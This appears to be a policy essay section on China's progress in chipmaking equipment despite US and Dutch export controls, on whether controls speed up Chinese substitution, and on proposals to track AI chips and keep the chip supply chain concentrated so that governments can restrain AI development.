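**Lithography.** In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna and reported that it planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent.

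Five machines hardly amount to "mass production." Killian (2026) reports in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, and that the Chinese machines depend on foreign parts, mostly from Japan. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, regards the first machines as a way to test the technology rather than to make chips in volume.

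China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. At 20 a year, Aishengna would take nine years to build as many. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year do not yet contradict that forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the July news as an embarrassment for it.

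Chinese EUV machines are further off. Overclock3D's *China sidesteps US ban with EUV chipmaking breakthrough* reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 and aims to make working chips by 2028. Notebookcheck's *China successfully develops EUV machine prototype* reports that former ASML engineers helped build it and that 2030 may be a more realistic date. The prototype had not made any chips by August 2026.

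In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source with 90 per cent Chinese components and an output of 15 watts (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML's sources produce several hundred watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. The announcements may also reflect the need for state-funded projects to show results.

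Chinese toolmakers sell competitive machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing, mostly for chips at 28 nanometres and above, according to Tom's Hardware. One of them, AMEC, says its etching tools also work for 5-nanometre chips. Chinese toolmakers are further behind in inspection. The weakest machine on a production line limits how advanced its chips can be. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably get as far as 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004.

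**Advanced logic.** SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with ASML's DUV machines, many of them stockpiled before the restrictions, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). McGuire testified that China could not make anything better at scale and was three generations behind the leading companies, up from two in 2019.

Chinese AI chips are nevertheless gaining customers at home. TrendForce projects that they will have half of the Chinese market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their market share can rise because the government keeps competitors out, even if they perform worse. McGuire put the best Chinese AI chip at a fifth of the performance of the best American one, and calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that the figure would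 fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027.

**Memory and design software.** CXMT had no measurable sales of high-bandwidth memory by mid-2026, but investors were keen to buy its shares, which rose by 470 per cent on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Chinese design software companies have shown new products at a trade fair, Tom's Hardware reports, but this does not establish whether anyone uses them to design advanced chips. The US restrictions of 2025 lasted only from May to July, which was too short for a real test.

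| Step | Announced or in testing | In regular use |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prototype machine, 15-watt light source | Nothing |
| Immersion DUV lithography | About five machines in 2026, 20 planned for 2027 | ASML's machines |
| Etching, deposition, cleaning, polishing | Tools for the most advanced chips | Chinese tools, mainly at 28 nanometres and above |
| Inspection | Tools from SiCarrier | Mostly American tools |
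| Advanced logic | Generations beyond 7 nanometres | 7-nanometre chips made on foreign machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT's attempts to enter the market | No measurable sales by mid-2026 |
| Design software | Products at a trade fair | Mostly American and German-owned software |

### Do controls hasten the day they stop working?

Critics argue that the controls undermine themselves. Chinese toolmakers that would otherwise have struggled to sell anything gain customers, while the American companies whose technology gives the US government its leverage lose revenue. With less revenue, those companies do less research, and their lead eventually shrinks.

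McGuire, who helped design the controls, thinks they work but have too many gaps. For example, Chinese fabs bought 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. On this view, the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry anyway, so selling it more machines would not have stopped it from building one.

According to the Washington think tank CEPA, the Chinese government presents Huawei's phones with Chinese-made chips as proof that the controls have failed, while American officials cite the same chips as proof that the controls work.

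There is good evidence that China's effort to build its own chip industry came before the controls. CSIS reports that China's capacity to make older kinds of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. That growth began years before BIS listed Huawei, in a part of the industry that the United States mostly did not restrict. But CSIS also reports that Chinese buyers of older chips now prefer domestic ones, partly because they fear future controls. The controls therefore seem to have strengthened an existing policy.

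The evidence for the claim about research budgets is weaker so far. The five largest toolmakers' revenue from China rose by about two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, while governments were tightening the rules. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* presents a study that found no effect of the recent controls on innovation, but Bonnet and colleagues cite another in which American suppliers of controlled products became less innovative. A ban on most equipment sales, as in the MATCH Act, would put much more pressure on research budgets than anything the toolmakers have faced.

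Controls can be worthwhile even if they speed up substitution. Suppose, with invented dates, that Chinese companies would have built their own EUV machine by 2045 if they could have bought ASML's in the meantime, and that the ban brings this forward to 2036. The ban keeps EUV machines out of Chinese fabs for 17 years, from 2019 to 2036, but the Dutch government loses nine years of leverage, from 2036 to 2045. That is a good exchange for a government that thinks the next decade of AI matters most, though it would be a bad one if Chinese companies could copy the controlled part in two years.

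Better evidence could narrow the disagreement:

- **Similar tools with different rules.** If Chinese toolmakers gained ground equally fast in controlled and uncontrolled tools, state policy would be the likelier cause. A jump only in controlled tools would support the critics. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the 2007 rule.
- **Purchases by fabs that still have a choice.** A fab that buys a Chinese machine when it could legally buy a better foreign one is acting on fear, price or government instructions. Interviews and tender documents might show which.
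- **Research spending.** Toolmakers that lost more Chinese sales should cut research more than similar companies that lost less, if the critics are right.
- **Output after a gap closes.** If Dutch engineers stopped servicing SMIC's machines and its production of 7-nanometre chips collapsed, the gap had been important. If production held up, Chinese engineers had already learned to do without them.

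EUV and immersion DUV already allow a rough comparison of complete and partial controls. The Dutch government blocked all exports of EUV machines to China, and no Chinese fab has made chips with EUV. It restricted immersion DUV only partly, and SMIC used that technology to reach 7 nanometres. This favours McGuire's side, but EUV is also much harder to copy, so the controls don't explain the whole difference.

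Aishengna's machines do not settle the matter either. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, the planned buyers are three of the companies that the MATCH Act would cut off from ASML. The threat of a ban gives them a strong reason to test even a poor machine. But the bill cannot have prompted the machines' development, because senators introduced it only in April 2026 and an immersion machine takes longer than three months to develop.

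### Why proposals to restrain AI depend on chip suppliers

Some AI safety researchers want to use the same chokepoints to slow AI everywhere, including in the United States. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may decide that more powerful AI is too dangerous to build, and should keep the ability to stop it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

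Under the agreement Barnett describes, countries would ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let inspectors from other countries check them. They would also track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* why tracking new chips looks feasible. Authorities would follow each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to an approved data centre, and shut down any fab they could not track. They would have few places to watch because few companies make AI chips, their memory and EUV machines. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

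Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include a register of where chips are, six would track production, and only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment. This is surprising, because tracking depends on there being few fabs, and equipment controls help keep the number small.

Monitoring the factories has no effect on chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to a particular company, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips.

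Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, this gives:

100,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 410 chips after five years at the slowest rate

100,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 28 chips after two years at the fastest

These are extrapolations, and progress may slow. But they show why Barnett also wants limits on AI research. Without such limits, control over new chips would gradually matter less even if ASML and TSMC never had a serious competitor.

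### Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

Barnett calls the concentration of chip production a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, or at least to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that are likely to accept inspections later.

The opposing argument is that a single supplier could be lost, such as TSMC in an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan. That risk is a good reason to build fabs elsewhere whether or not governments ever agree to restrain AI, while such an agreement is only hypothetical.

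Inspectors need there to be few factories, in countries whose governments cooperate, and buyers need factories that are unlikely to fail at the same time. A small number of factories could meet both needs, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to.

| Way to spread production | What buyers gain | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| More TSMC fabs in the United States | Less dependence on Taiwan | Little, since the owner is the same |
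| More advanced orders for Samsung and Intel | Less dependence on Taiwan and TSMC | Little, since both are already well known |
| A second maker of EUV machines in an allied country | Protection if ASML cannot deliver | Some control over who can build a fab |
| A complete Chinese supply chain | Security for Chinese buyers | Any control that does not depend on Chinese consent |

Governments could therefore spread fabs among a few friendly countries while tightly controlling lithography machines. Barnett's minimum version would allow this. His argument is strong for the machines but does not justify leaving most advanced fabs on one island.

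Barnett expects an agreement to be built around the United States and China, but today's controls give China a strong reason to build fabs and machines that no foreign government can influence. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, which they can access only with China's permission. If the United States lifted the controls to avoid this, Chinese fabs could expand sooner with foreign machines.

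Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible and leave sovereignty aside. But China would have to remain dependent on companies that the United States has used against it for years. It would probably ask for a guaranteed supply of chips for its monitored data centres in return for opening SMIC's fabs to inspectors. Such a guarantee is worth most to China while its own fabs cannot make enough advanced chips.
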